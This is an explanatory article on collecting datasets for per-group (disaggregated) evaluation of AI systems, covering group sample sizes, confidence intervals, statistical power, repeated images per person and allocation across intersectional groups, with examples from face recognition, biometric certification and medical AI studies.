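# Collecting datasets for disaggregated evaluation: group sizes, variation within groups, and labels

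## What a per-group evaluation needs from its data

A disaggregated evaluation measures and reports an AI system's performance separately for each group of people. A group is a set of people who share a value of some factor, such as an age band or a range of skin tones. An intersectional group, such as women over 60, combines two or more factors. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) compares the practice with drug regulation, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires separate clinical trial results by race, gender and age. Researchers have used disaggregated evaluations to show that commercial speech recognisers make many more word errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, and that object classifiers do worse on household photographs from poorer countries.

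Per-group evaluation is useful because one overall score can hide a complete failure on one group. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a test set with 100 data points, 90 from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A right and every B wrong is 90% accurate overall but 0% accurate for group B.

How much a score can hide depends on the group's share of the test set. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026), in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, work out the worst case by assigning every error to one group:

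lowest possible group performance = 1 − (1 − overall performance) / group's share

For group B, the lowest possible figure is 1 − 0.1/0.1, or zero. In studies of one chest X-ray product, women made up 47% of patients on average, and the product caught 84% of disease cases overall. It could have caught as few as 66% of the cases in women. A product could miss every case in a group with a 14% share and still catch 85% overall. These are only bounds, and finding the real figure requires counting each group's errors separately. Few evaluators do that. Among 545 validation studies of radiology AI already on the market, Walston and colleagues found 77 that gave both patient numbers and performance for any groups by sex, age or race and ethnicity. Recent studies were not significantly more likely to do so than older ones.

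### The 2018 test of gender classifiers

*Gender Shades* (2018), by Buolamwini and Gebru, made the practice widely known. In April and May 2017 they tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face in a photograph as male or female. The test images were official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled this set themselves because existing sets had very few darker-skinned women. One US government benchmark of 500 people included only about 22 (4.4%).

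Each face got a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale from dermatology. Types I to III counted as lighter and IV to VI as darker, and crossing skin type with gender gave four intersectional groups. The error rates, in per cent, were these:

| Classifier (2017) | Overall | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
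| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

Splitting by one factor at a time would have missed much of this. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, and neither number gives away the 20.8% where the two overlap. (The paper defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value. For Microsoft and IBM, though, the four group rates weighted by group size average to the overall rate, so it is safe to read each one as the share of the group that the classifier got wrong.)

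These numbers are out of date. According to the survey of earlier work in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the vendors updated their systems after the study came out and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women.

### Error rates and their uncertainty

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of cases in which an error was possible. Many systems can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a report of something that is absent, such as a match between photographs of two different people. A false negative is a failure to report something that is present. The false positive rate is the number of false positives divided by the number of cases where the thing is absent, and the false negative rate is the number of false negatives divided by the number of cases where it is present. The two errors can harm different people. Barocas and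 colleagues point out that when a face recognition system controls an office door, a false negative harms the employee it shuts out, while a false positive harms the employer by letting in a stranger.

A group can do well on one error rate and badly on another. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test of face search software on 401 people. British police were using the software for about 25,000 searches a month, according to the UK government's *Summary* (2025) of the results. The software returns a candidate from a database when the similarity score passes a threshold. With the threshold at 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false positive 9.9% of the time for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.0% for white men. At 0.9 there were no false positives for any group, but the software found the right person in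 only 83.0% of searches for Black men, compared with 90.1% for Black women.

These rates come from samples, and another sample of the same size would have given slightly different ones. The standard error measures how much a rate typically varies from one sample to the next. For an error rate p from n independent cases, it is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate. Over repeated samples, about 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true rate.

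Suppose an evaluator tests a system on two groups, C and D, with one photograph per person:

| Group | People | Errors | Error rate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 100 | 10 | 10% | 3.0 points | 4.1% to 15.9% |
| D | 400 | 20 | 5% | 1.1 points | 2.9% to 7.1% |
| C, enlarged | 400 | 40 | 10% | 1.5 points | 7.1% to 12.9% |

The system fails twice as often on C as on D. The standard error of the five-point gap is √(3.0² + 1.1²), or 3.2 points, so the interval for the gap runs from −1.3 to 11.3 points. This includes zero, so the data are consistent with equal error rates for the two groups. Quadrupling the number of people in C to 400, with the same error rates, would halve C's standard error and narrow the interval to between 1.4 and 8.6 points, which excludes zero.

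The test of the police software had the same difficulty with real people. The sample included 60 Black women and 51 Black men, and the seven-point difference between them at the 0.9 threshold narrowly missed the usual 5% significance level (p = 0.051, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 5.1% of the time). The National Physical Laboratory warned that a smaller sample would have had less statistical power, which is the probability of detecting a gap that exists.

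The simple formula also fails when errors are very rare. The South African portraits in the 2018 study included about 27 lighter-skinned women, and none of the three classifiers misclassified any of them. The formula then gives a standard error of zero, even though a classifier with a true error rate of 10% would still get all 27 right about 6% of the time.

### What the data must supply

Besides a large enough sample from each group, the dataset needs realistic variation within each group, labels for group membership, and labels for conditions. A condition is any circumstance other than group membership that can change performance, such as lighting, pose or the camera.

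A per-group evaluation first needs enough people in each group. Walston and colleagues estimated that 14 of 21 datasets for testing tuberculosis detection may be too small to compare men and women. One of them had 1,232 patients, but only about a tenth had tuberculosis, and only those patients can be used to measure how often the software misses the disease. Under a standard sample size formula, the comparison required at least 139 tuberculosis patients of each sex, or nearly 2,800 patients in all at that prevalence.

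A large number of pictures does not help if they all come from the same easy setting. Poor light degrades face detection more for people with darker skin than for people with lighter skin, so a test only in good light will miss a gap that users will encounter. Barocas and colleagues also describe a shop that counts customers with a wall-mounted camera. Well-lit, front-facing test images would reveal little about how that system performs. Light and pose also varied little in the parliamentary portraits that Buolamwini and Gebru used. They called their sample optimistic and expected higher error rates on ordinary photographs.

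Labels of group membership are often missing. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2026), in *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities*, pooled 1.1 million skin images from 29 public datasets and trained a model to fill gaps in their records. This raised the share of images with a skin type by 97.1 percentage points, so fewer than 3% can have had one originally. Based largely on the model's predictions, the two darkest skin types make up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of dermatology patients worldwide. Darker-skinned patients are therefore underrepresented, and without labels an evaluator cannot use even the data from those who are included. Studies that include such patients may also not report results for them separately. One review covered by Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues (2026), in *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening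 Pathway?*, found 22 studies whose training data included at least 10% skin of colour, none of which gave results by skin type.

Labels of conditions are the easiest to forget, but a gap between groups is hard to interpret without them. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that face recognition systems had a higher false negative rate for Asian people than for Black or white people. NIST noted that the cause might be the time between the two photographs in each pair, which differed between the groups. This problem is called confounding. A condition that affects performance is distributed differently across groups, so its effect gets mixed up with the effect of group membership. An analyst can compare the groups on pairs with similar intervals only if the interval is known for every pair.

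Skin type and image quality were correlated in Buolamwini and Gebru's dataset, because the European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose than the African ones. The researchers had no labels for lighting or pose, so they used country as a rough substitute and looked at South Africa alone, where the images were consistent and skin types varied most. Microsoft's error rate there was 23.8% for darker women and zero for the other three groups. This is decent evidence that image quality wasn't the whole explanation, though it rests on only 91 lighter-skinned people. They also left open whether skin itself was responsible, since darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training data.

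Labels cannot separate the effects of two conditions that always occur together. If every person with glasses is badly lit, and nobody else is, you cannot tell from the data whether the glasses or the lighting causes the errors. Labels can help only if the dataset also includes people with one condition but not the other.

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use causal models to show that even a predictor that makes the best possible use of its inputs will generally score differently across groups whose members differ in, for example, health. In some cases the whole gap arises because a confounder is unevenly distributed across the groups, and an evaluator who has recorded the confounder can control for it. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues conclude that equal scores are an unreliable sign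 of fairness. They also warn that if people were selected into the dataset in a biased way, the comparison may be invalid unless the evaluator makes explicit assumptions about that bias.

### How the purpose sets the standard

How fully a dataset must meet these requirements depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Barocas and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evaluation. In a confirmatory evaluation, the evaluator seeks conclusive evidence about a hypothesis stated in advance, much as in a scientific experiment. In an exploratory evaluation, the evaluator looks for possible gaps without trying to settle whether they are real, and the findings can supply hypotheses for a later confirmatory evaluation.

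They judge that most well-known disaggregated evaluations are best understood as exploratory, because a confirmatory evaluation has to account for every factor that can affect performance, which is very hard to do. For face analysis, the known factors include age, facial hair, hairstyle, glasses, expression and pose, in addition to race, gender and skin tone. Four groups, three kinds of lighting, three poses, and glasses on or off make 72 combinations, and each needs data. They therefore advise limiting confirmatory work to a few important groups, in settings where few other factors matter.

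The 2018 study falls short of that standard. Light and pose were roughly constant, but the study did not account for age, expression, hairstyle, glasses or image resolution across the full set. With about 270 darker-skinned women, the standard error on Microsoft's 20.8% error rate is around 2.5 points, so sampling error cannot explain the gap between that rate and zero errors on lighter-skinned men. The cause of the gap remains uncertain, as does its size on other kinds of photograph.

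The data needed also depends on whose experience the evaluation is about. When the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, it looked at the scores that particular defendants had received. Answering a question like that requires records from the system's own use, and the evaluator can't choose the conditions. If the records cover everyone concerned, the evaluator can calculate the gap between groups directly, and needs a confidence interval only to extend the finding to other people.

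Data for an evaluation meant to hold for future users, like NIST's, is harder to collect because the people and conditions in it must resemble those the system will encounter. If the evaluation is also confirmatory, Barocas and colleagues want the groups to be roughly balanced, with enough data on each. These requirements conflict when a group is rare, since a test set that mirrors the users will contain few people from that group. An evaluator who wants a firm answer about the group has to recruit more of its members than a representative sample would include.

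## How many people each group needs

An evaluator can work out how many people to recruit from each group before collecting any data. The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the performance measure, which settles which cases count.
2. Choose how precisely to measure each group's error rate, or the smallest performance gap worth detecting.
3. Compute how many independent cases this takes.
4. Convert cases into people, allowing for several images or recordings of the same person and for people who drop out.

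The second step is a judgement about what matters to the people affected, which cannot be made by statistics alone. ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024) is the international standard for comparing face, fingerprint and other biometric systems across groups. It requires testers to write down, before the test, the size of gap they are interested in and their target sample size. They must also state the risk they accept of finding a gap that does not exist (a type I error) and of missing one that does (a type II error). Statistical power is one minus the second risk. The standard does not specify an acceptable gap, but it notes that regulators and procurement guidelines can.

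### Which cases count

Sample size formulas give the number of cases needed in a measure's denominator, which may include only a small share of the people tested. Suppose 1,000 women take part in a test of diagnostic software, and 5% of them have the disease. Only those 50 women count towards the false negative rate. If the software misses five of them, the rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.3% to 21.4%. The other 950 women determine the false positive rate, and a 10% rate among them would have an interval from 8.3% to 12.1%. To get 384 women with the disease, the evaluator would have to recruit 7,680 women.

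Recruiting patients who already have a diagnosis avoids most of that work. This works for measuring the false negative rate, although diagnosed patients may have more advanced disease that is easier to detect. It distorts any measure calculated over people both with and without the disease, such as overall accuracy.

In face recognition, a false negative can occur only when comparing two photographs of the same person, and a false positive only when comparing photographs of two different people. A test with n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of different people, so 245 people make 29,890 pairs. These pairs are not independent, because each person appears in 244 of them.

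Some performance measures depend on a group's size or make-up, so they can show a gap between groups where none exists. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, present software for testing medical imaging models group by group. They warn against comparing groups on expected calibration error, which measures how far predicted probabilities differ from actual frequencies. Its value depends on the number of cases, so two groups of different sizes can get different scores even when the model is equally well calibrated for both. They also advise against the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on how common the condition is in each group.

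A test needs more people if it measures gaps in error rates as ratios rather than differences. Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, simulated a biometric system with a false negative rate of 2.5% for everyone. With 400 people in six groups and ten attempts each, the 95% margin for chance variation was about 3.5 percentage points either side of the overall rate. Expressed as a ratio, the margin was a factor of 536, because some groups had almost no errors in some of the resampled data. With 1,200 people, the margins were 1.8 points and a factor of 2.8. The average group had about 17 errors in the smaller test and 50 in the larger one.

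### Measuring one group's error rate

The formula for a 95% confidence interval can be turned round to give a sample size. If h is the largest acceptable distance on either side of the observed rate, then h = z√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the expected error rate and z is 1.96. Solving for n gives the number of cases:

n = z²p(1 − p) / h²

Measuring an error rate near 10% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes 1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or about 384 cases in each group. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many.

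The formula requires a guess at the error rate the evaluator wants to measure. A pilot or an earlier test can provide this guess, but an average across all users may be lower than the group's rate. At an error rate of 20%, the same 3-point margin requires about 683 cases. An evaluator with no idea of the rate can use 50%, which gives the largest sample size, about 1,067 cases.

An estimate of the gap between two groups is less precise than the estimate for either group. If each group's interval is ±3 points, the interval for the gap is ±3√2, or about ±4.2 points.

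### Detecting a gap between two groups

An observed difference between two groups is statistically significant at the two-sided 5% level when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, only about half of all samples would show a significant difference, which means the test would have about 50% power. For 80% power, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. The evaluator therefore needs a sample large enough that the smallest gap of interest is at least 2.8 standard errors.

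For error rates p₁ and p₂ and groups of equal size, the number of cases in each group is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The first term uses the average rate p̄ because the significance test starts by assuming that both groups share one rate. *On Demographic Bias in Fingerprint Recognition* (2022) uses a pooled rate like this to test whether a system recognises two demographic groups equally well.

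| Error rates to tell apart | Cases per group, 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 199 |
| 5% and 10% | 435 |
| 10% and 15% | 686 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,319 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,841 |

The 384 cases needed to measure a 10% error rate to within 3 points are therefore too few to detect a five-point gap reliably. Low error rates require especially large samples. An evaluator needs more than 2,300 cases from each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%, even though one rate is twice the other. Raising the power from 80% to 90% adds about a third to every number in the table. These numbers are for one planned comparison. Comparing many groups, including intersectional ones, requires more data.

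### When errors are rare

A good biometric system may make no errors in a test. The rule of three then gives a 95% upper bound on its true error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which equals 5% when p is about 3/n. After 300 trials without an error, the bound is therefore about 1%, since a system with a higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of such a result.

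No classifier made an error on the roughly 27 lighter-skinned South African women in Buolamwini and Gebru's dataset, so the upper bound on each classifier's error rate for this group is about 3/27, or 11%.

Planning a test around an error-free result is risky. A system with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without an error. Even a system with a true rate of 0.1% would make at least one error in about 26% of such tests.

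Where errors do occur, biometric testers use the rule of 30. Once a test has recorded 30 errors, the tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed rate. For an observed rate of 1%, that range is roughly 0.7% to 1.3%. The rule works because a count of k rare errors has a standard error of about √k. For 30 errors, this is 5.5, or 18% of the count. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors each way, which is 30% of the count. A tester needs about 3,000 trials to see 30 errors if the expected error rate is 1%, and about 30,000 if it is 0.1%. The general international standard on biometric testing, ISO/IEC 19795-1, has sections on both rules, according to the German standards institute DIN.

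### Confidence intervals for small groups

The usual 95% confidence interval takes its standard error from the observed error rate, so it has zero width whenever a group has no errors. In a group of 40 people with a true error rate of 5%, this happens 13% of the time, and each time the interval misses the true rate, although a 95% interval should miss it only 5% of the time.

Wilson's interval avoids the problem. It contains every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that would apply if the candidate were true. For an observed rate p̂, its limits are:

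[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With two errors among 40 people, the usual 95% interval for the error rate runs from −1.8% to 11.8%, which includes impossible negative values. Wilson's interval runs from 1.4% to 16.5%. With no errors among the 40, Wilson's interval runs from 0% to 8.8%. Sutariya and Petersen use Wilson's interval for accuracy and other measures that are simple proportions.

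The area under the ROC curve requires a different method. It is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. DeLong's interval, which is commonly used for this measure, estimates uncertainty from how much the rankings vary within the sample. If the system ranks every positive case above every negative one, the rankings don't vary and the interval again shrinks to a point. Sutariya and Petersen's software switches to a method by Robert Newcombe for perfect rankings and for all groups of 50 or fewer, because DeLong's interval too often misses the true value in those cases.

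### Several images of the same person

All these formulas assume independent cases. Two photographs of one person are not independent, because whatever made the system fail on the first is likely to affect the second. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the outcomes for one person are. It is 0 if knowing one outcome does not help predict another, and 1 if a person's outcomes are always the same.

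Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups*, give the variance of an error rate p from n people with m attempts each:

variance = p(1 − p) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) / nm

Without the factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ, called the design effect, this would be the variance for nm independent cases. Dividing the number of images by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would be equally informative. If an evaluator has 600 images of 100 people, six of each, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3, or 2.5, so the 600 images provide as much information as 240 independent ones. Taking more photographs of the same people cannot raise the effective sample size above n/ρ, which is about 333 here.

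Uneven numbers of images per person reduce the effective sample size further. If 50 of those people supplied 11 images each and the other 50 supplied one each, the total would still be 600. In the formula, m would become the sum of the squared image counts divided by the total, or about 10.2. The design effect would rise to 3.75 and the effective sample size would fall to 160.

The evaluator can estimate ρ from a pilot or from an earlier test of a similar system. Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues simulated values from 0.05 to 0.45 to cover estimates from earlier biometric data. With 600 images of 100 people, the effective sample size would be 480 independent images at the lowest value and 185 at the highest. In their simulations, the number of people affected the margin of error more than any other factor they varied, including the number of attempts per person. An evaluator with a fixed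 budget should therefore usually recruit another person before taking another photograph of someone already included.

The analysis also has to account for having several images from each person. Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data, with replacement, and measuring how much the result varies. If the analyst draws people and keeps all of each person's attempts together, the uncertainty interval reflects the number of people. Drawing individual images instead would usually make the interval too narrow. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) resamples people to set its 95% error bounds.

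### From cases to people

Dropouts, unusable recordings and missing labels reduce the number of usable cases, so the evaluator has to recruit more people than the evaluation needs. If the evaluator expects to keep a share r of the people recruited, the number to recruit is the number needed divided by r.

Suppose an evaluator wants to detect a gap between error rates of 10% and 15%, plans to take six photographs of each person, expects ρ to be 0.3, and expects to lose 20% of participants. The comparison requires 686 independent cases per group. Multiplying by the design effect of 2.5 gives 1,715 photographs, or 286 people at six photographs each. Dividing by 0.8 to allow for the lost participants gives 358 people to recruit from each group.

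Recruiting extra people can replace those lost from the dataset, but it does not remove bias if the losses are related to performance. For example, if a camera cannot capture some faces, the dataset will leave out the people for whom the system works worst. The evaluator should report the number of these failures in each group alongside the error rate. ISO/IEC includes failures to enrol a person and failures to capture a usable sample among the measures that testers can compare between groups.

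### What biometric standards require

ISO/IEC's standard on demographic groups has a clause on sample size requirements and an annex with an example calculation. Both are in the paid edition, which costs 135 Swiss francs. ISO/IEC lists the standard as due for revision. Testing against the standard can take more people than an ordinary performance test. The test laboratory iBeta recruits more subjects to enlarge its demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta expands biometrics testing to demographic bias*.

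FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) gives actual numbers. FIDO is an industry body that certifies biometric systems for signing in to devices and for checking a person's face against an identity document. The minimum number of test subjects is 25 or 245 for sign-in systems, depending on the level of certification, and 25 or 100 for identity checks. Each subject makes ten attempts to be recognised. The shares of each group are:

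| Factor | Groups | Share of test subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–30, 31–50, 51 and over | 25–40% each |
| Gender | Men, women | 40–60% each |
| Skin tone (ten-point Monk scale) | 1–3, 4–6, 7–10 | 25–40% each |

FIDO's additional evaluation by demographic group is optional and requires 245 subjects for either kind of system. To pass, the system must have an observed false negative rate below 6% in every age, gender and skin tone group. Subjects can also give their gender as "other", but FIDO does not analyse that group because it expects too few people to be in it.

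FIDO says it compares each group with a fixed limit because the groups are small, with "50+ per group". It used simulations to choose a limit of 6%, so that a group with no real difference would have less than a 5% chance of appearing different. It cites a paper by Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, in which one simulated test leads to the same figure. That test had 400 people, a true error rate of 2.5% for everyone and a correlation of 0.2 between attempts. The 95% margin across all groups was 3.5 points, which puts the upper limit at 6%.

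The limit therefore protects vendors from false alarms but is less good at detecting real gaps. The smallest age or skin tone group that FIDO allows is a quarter of 245, or 62 people, who make 620 attempts. With a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, so these attempts provide about as much information as 221 independent ones. A system with a true error rate of 8% for this group would fail the test about 86% of the time. A system with a true rate of 5% for the group would pass about three times in four, even if its rate for everyone else were 2.5%.

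To detect that doubling from 2.5% to 5% with 80% power, a tester would need 906 independent attempts per group, or about 254 people making ten attempts each. FIDO requires fewer people than that for the whole test. With the number of people FIDO requires, a tester can support the claim that no group has a very high false negative rate, but not the claim that the groups have similar rates.

In fingerprint tests, FIDO lets laboratories count up to four fingers of one person as separate subjects, so a group can have fewer people than subjects. At least 123 different people must take part, but a group that makes up a quarter of them would have only about 31 people. Two fingers of the same person carry less information than fingers of two people, because they may share dry skin or an awkward way of touching the sensor.

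FIDO's demographic evaluation also leaves out false positives, the type of error for which the British police software described earlier had a large gap between Black women and white men. FIDO calculates that 180 people would make enough pairs to support a claim that the false positive rate is below 1 in 10,000, if there were no errors and the tester accepted 80% confidence. To make the same claim about pairs of people within one group, a tester would need 180 people from that group. A group of 62 makes only 1,891 pairs, which under the same conditions would support a claim of a rate below about 1 in 1,200. The FIDO Alliance advertises the programmes in its *FIDO Biometric Certification FAQ* as assessing bias by skin tone, age and gender. A buyer who relies on that description should check that the certificate includes the optional evaluation, and should ask for false positive results separately.

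### When a test finds no significant gap

A result that is not statistically significant can mean that the groups are similar or that the sample was too small to show a difference. To tell these apart, the evaluator needs to know which gaps the data can rule out.

Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, report this in unusual detail. Their company, Anterior, makes software that helps US health insurers decide whether to approve a treatment in advance. The software recommends either approval or referral to a human reviewer. They compared its recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 real cases and counted each disagreement as an error. Before looking at the gaps between groups, they chose 5 percentage points as the smallest gap that would matter and required 80% power to detect it.

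| Groups compared | Cases | Error rates | 95% interval for the gap (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 6,505 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.74 to 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Ages 22–50 and 51+ | 6,786 | 5.8%, 6.3% | −1.69 to 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Lower and higher socioeconomic status | 1,929 | 5.9%, 5.7% | −2.55 to 2.83 | 0.88 |
| Non-white and white | 920 | 6.7%, 7.3% | −4.82 to 3.68 | 0.51 |

None of the four gaps is statistically significant. But the test for race had only about a 50% chance of detecting a five-point gap, and Selvaraj and colleagues call that result inconclusive rather than evidence of equal performance.

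The power was 0.51 partly because Selvaraj and colleagues took race from the medical documents, and only 13% of cases had a usable record of it. The groups also appear to have been uneven, as the width of the interval implies only about 170 cases in the smaller one. Detecting a rise from 7.3% to 12.3% with 80% power takes about 554 cases in each group.

Once the data are in, the interval is more informative than the power. The interval for race lies just inside the five-point band, so on its own it would rule out a gap that large. But it doesn't account for the insurers' guidelines, some of which produce more errors than others. When Selvaraj and colleagues controlled for the guideline and one other factor at a time, all three intervals for race extended beyond the band; one ran from −4.72 to 5.50 points. This is the stronger reason to regard the result as inconclusive.

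The other three results depend on whether five points is the right threshold. With error rates around 6%, a five-point gap would mean that one group had nearly twice the error rate of the other. With a two-point threshold, the findings for sex and age would still hold because their intervals lie within two points of zero, but the interval for socioeconomic status extends beyond that range.

An evaluator who wants to show that two groups are similar should plan for that from the start. The whole confidence interval for the difference has to fit inside the range chosen to count as similar, which takes more data than detecting a gap of the same size. If both groups have a true error rate of 10%, about 757 cases per group give an 80% chance that the 95% interval will fall within five percentage points of zero. For a range of two points either side of zero, the same chance requires about 4,729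 cases per group.

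## Dividing the sample among groups

A fixed budget rarely covers enough people from every group, so the evaluator has to decide how to divide the sample. Proportional allocation matches each group's share of the sample to its share of the system's users. Equal allocation takes the same number of people from every group.

Suppose a system has 100,000 users, 5% of them from a minority group, and makes errors on 10% of users in both groups. The evaluator can test 2,000 people. The standard errors, in percentage points, depend on how many come from each group:

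| Minority and majority sample | Standard error of the gap | Standard error of the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1,900 (proportional) | 3.1 | 0.67 |
| 500 and 1,500 | 1.5 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 (equal) | 1.3 | 0.90 |

For the evaluator to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, it would have to be about 8.6 points with the proportional sample, but only 3.8 points with equal groups. Nearly all the uncertainty in the proportional sample comes from having only 100 people in the minority group. Even if the evaluator tested all 95,000 other users, the standard error of the gap would still be 3.0 points. *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) explains how to choose the group sizes, including unequal ones, that give the most power.

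Test sets taken from ordinary records are usually unbalanced in the same way. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a model that detects enlarged hearts on chest X-rays, using 12,635 images of White patients and 1,164 of Black patients. The model detected 43% of cases in White patients, with a 95% margin of error of 2 points, and 60% in Black patients, with a margin of 6 points.

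### Weighting an unbalanced sample

An equal sample contains far more of the minority than the user base does, so its raw average is misleading. If the true error rates were 20% for the minority and 10% for the majority, the raw average would be 15%, but only 10.5% of users would experience an error. The evaluator can recover the correct figure by weighting each group's rate by its share of users:

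overall error rate = 0.05 × minority rate + 0.95 × majority rate

Another way is to weight each person by the number of users they represent. The equal sample includes one in five minority users and one in 95 majority users, so the weights are 5 and 95.

Weighting reduces precision, because half the sample determines 95% of the result. In the example with 10% error in both groups, the standard error of the overall rate is 0.9 points, compared with 0.7 for the proportional sample. A proportional sample of 1,105 people would be equally precise. The 500 and 1,500 split avoids most of this loss and still halves the standard error of the gap, so it is a good compromise for an evaluator who needs both figures.

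A smaller minority sample is also easier to recruit. If the evaluator can identify minority members only by asking people, finding 1,000 of them means contacting about 20,000 people, while finding 500 means contacting about 10,000.

### Allocation by variance

Some groups have more variable outcomes than others, and an evaluator can take more people from those groups. The classical formula is Neyman allocation, which *Optimal Multi-way Decision Trees for Stratified Sampling in Online Controlled Experiments* (2026) gives as:

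people from group h = n × N_h S_h / (sum of N_k S_k over all groups)

Here n is the total sample, N_h is the group's size in the population and S_h is the standard deviation of its outcomes. For an error rate p, S_h is √(p(1 − p)). This formula minimises the standard error of the overall rate. When every group has the same error rate, it reduces to proportional allocation, which was the worst of the three options for measuring the gap.

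The most precise estimate of a gap between two groups comes from allocating the sample in proportion to S_h alone, regardless of population size. This is seldom much better than an equal split. With error rates of 20% and 10%, a sample of 2,000 would include 1,143 people from the first group and 857 from the second, and the standard error of the gap would fall from 1.58 points to 1.57. Gains can be small for overall averages too. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026) reports only modest improvements over proportional allocation in two applications, even with the true variances known in advance. In practice, an evaluator would have to estimate those variances from a pilot.

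The evaluator must separately decide how much each group should count. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) derives a similar rule for fitting predictors to two groups, in which a group gets more of the sample if its outcomes are noisier or the decision-maker gives it more weight. An evaluator who cares equally about every group's result has a reason to sample the groups equally, whatever their share of users.

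### Intersectional groups

Each additional factor multiplies the number of groups. FIDO's biometric tests use three age bands, two genders and three skin tone ranges, which make 18 intersectional groups. With FIDO's 245 test subjects, these groups would average fewer than 14 people each, and some could be empty because FIDO sets shares for only one factor at a time. Telling error rates of 10% and 20% apart requires 199 cases per group, or 3,582 people across all 18 groups.

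*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes FHIBE, Sony AI's dataset for testing image models for bias. It contains 10,318 images of 1,981 people. The labels include five age groups, six pronoun categories, 20 ancestry subregions and six skin types, which could form 3,600 combinations. FHIBE has images for 1,234 of them. These groups range in size from one image to 1,129, with a median of nine. The main participants supplied about six images each on average, so a group with nine images may contain only one or two people. The groups also overlap, because a person with several ancestries counts towards a group for each one.

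Without ancestry, FHIBE has 92 groups with a median of 42 images. Xiang and colleagues compare it with other datasets on groups by gender, age and skin tone, using pronouns for gender in FHIBE:

| Dataset | Groups | Median size | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 92 | 42 | 1,168 | 1 |
| CCv1 | 62 | 38 | 129 | 1 |
| CCv2 | 137 | 5 | 909 | 1 |
| FACET | 82 | 284 | 12,506 | 1 |

CCv1 and CCv2 are two versions of Casual Conversations, a set of videos from Meta. Their group sizes appear to be numbers of people, while the others are numbers of images. CCv1 has 45,186 video frames, but its 62 groups have at most 129 members each, or 7,998 in total.

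CCv2 has 5,567 people and CCv1 has 3,011, but the median group is much smaller in CCv2. A larger sample adds few people to rare intersections if most of the extra people belong to groups that are already large. To avoid this, the evaluator can choose the important intersections before recruiting and set a quota for each one.

FACET, also from Meta, has the largest median group, but it does not identify individuals, so an evaluator cannot tell how many different people a group contains or calculate the group's effective sample size. Google's MIAP dataset, which isn't in the table because it has no skin tone labels, has the same problem. Its four groups, defined by gender and age, contain from 254 to 21,195 images each.

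### Gaps that arise by chance

The more groups an evaluator compares, the larger the expected gap between the best and worst results, even if the true error rate is the same for every group. Take ten groups of 50 people, all with a true error rate of 10%. The standard error for each group is 4.2 points. On average, the lowest observed error rate will be about 4% and the highest about 17%, a gap of 13 points. With 500 people in each group, the expected gap is about 4 points. With 100 groups of 50, it is about 21 points.

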